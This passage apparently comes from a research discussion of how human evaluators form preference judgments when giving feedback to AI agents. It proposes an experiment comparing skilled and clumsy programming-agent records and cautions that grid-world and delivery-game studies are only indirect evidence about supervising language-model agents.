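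Evaluators' feedback may also depend on what they think it will be used for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would shape a learning system.

The same person could therefore produce both results, by comparing an action with the learner's habits while imagining that the rest of the task will go well. To test this, a researcher could show evaluators the record of either a skilled or a clumsy programming agent, then ask them to choose between the standard fix and restructuring the code. If they chose restructuring only after seeing the skilled agent's record, they would be assuming that the same agent finishes the task. If the record made no difference, they would probably be imagining that they or an ideal agent would finish it. Comparing expert with novice evaluators could help show which.

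All these human studies used simple tasks. People who know the rules of a small grid can at least estimate the best way to finish, but an overseer judging one step of a long software project often can't, and may rely more on their own abilities or on the agent's past work. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also note that language-model training mostly uses preferences between single responses and that, to their knowledge, few developers have trained models on preferences over multi-turn interactions. Choices in a delivery game are therefore only indirect evidence of what people assume when they supervise a language-model agent.
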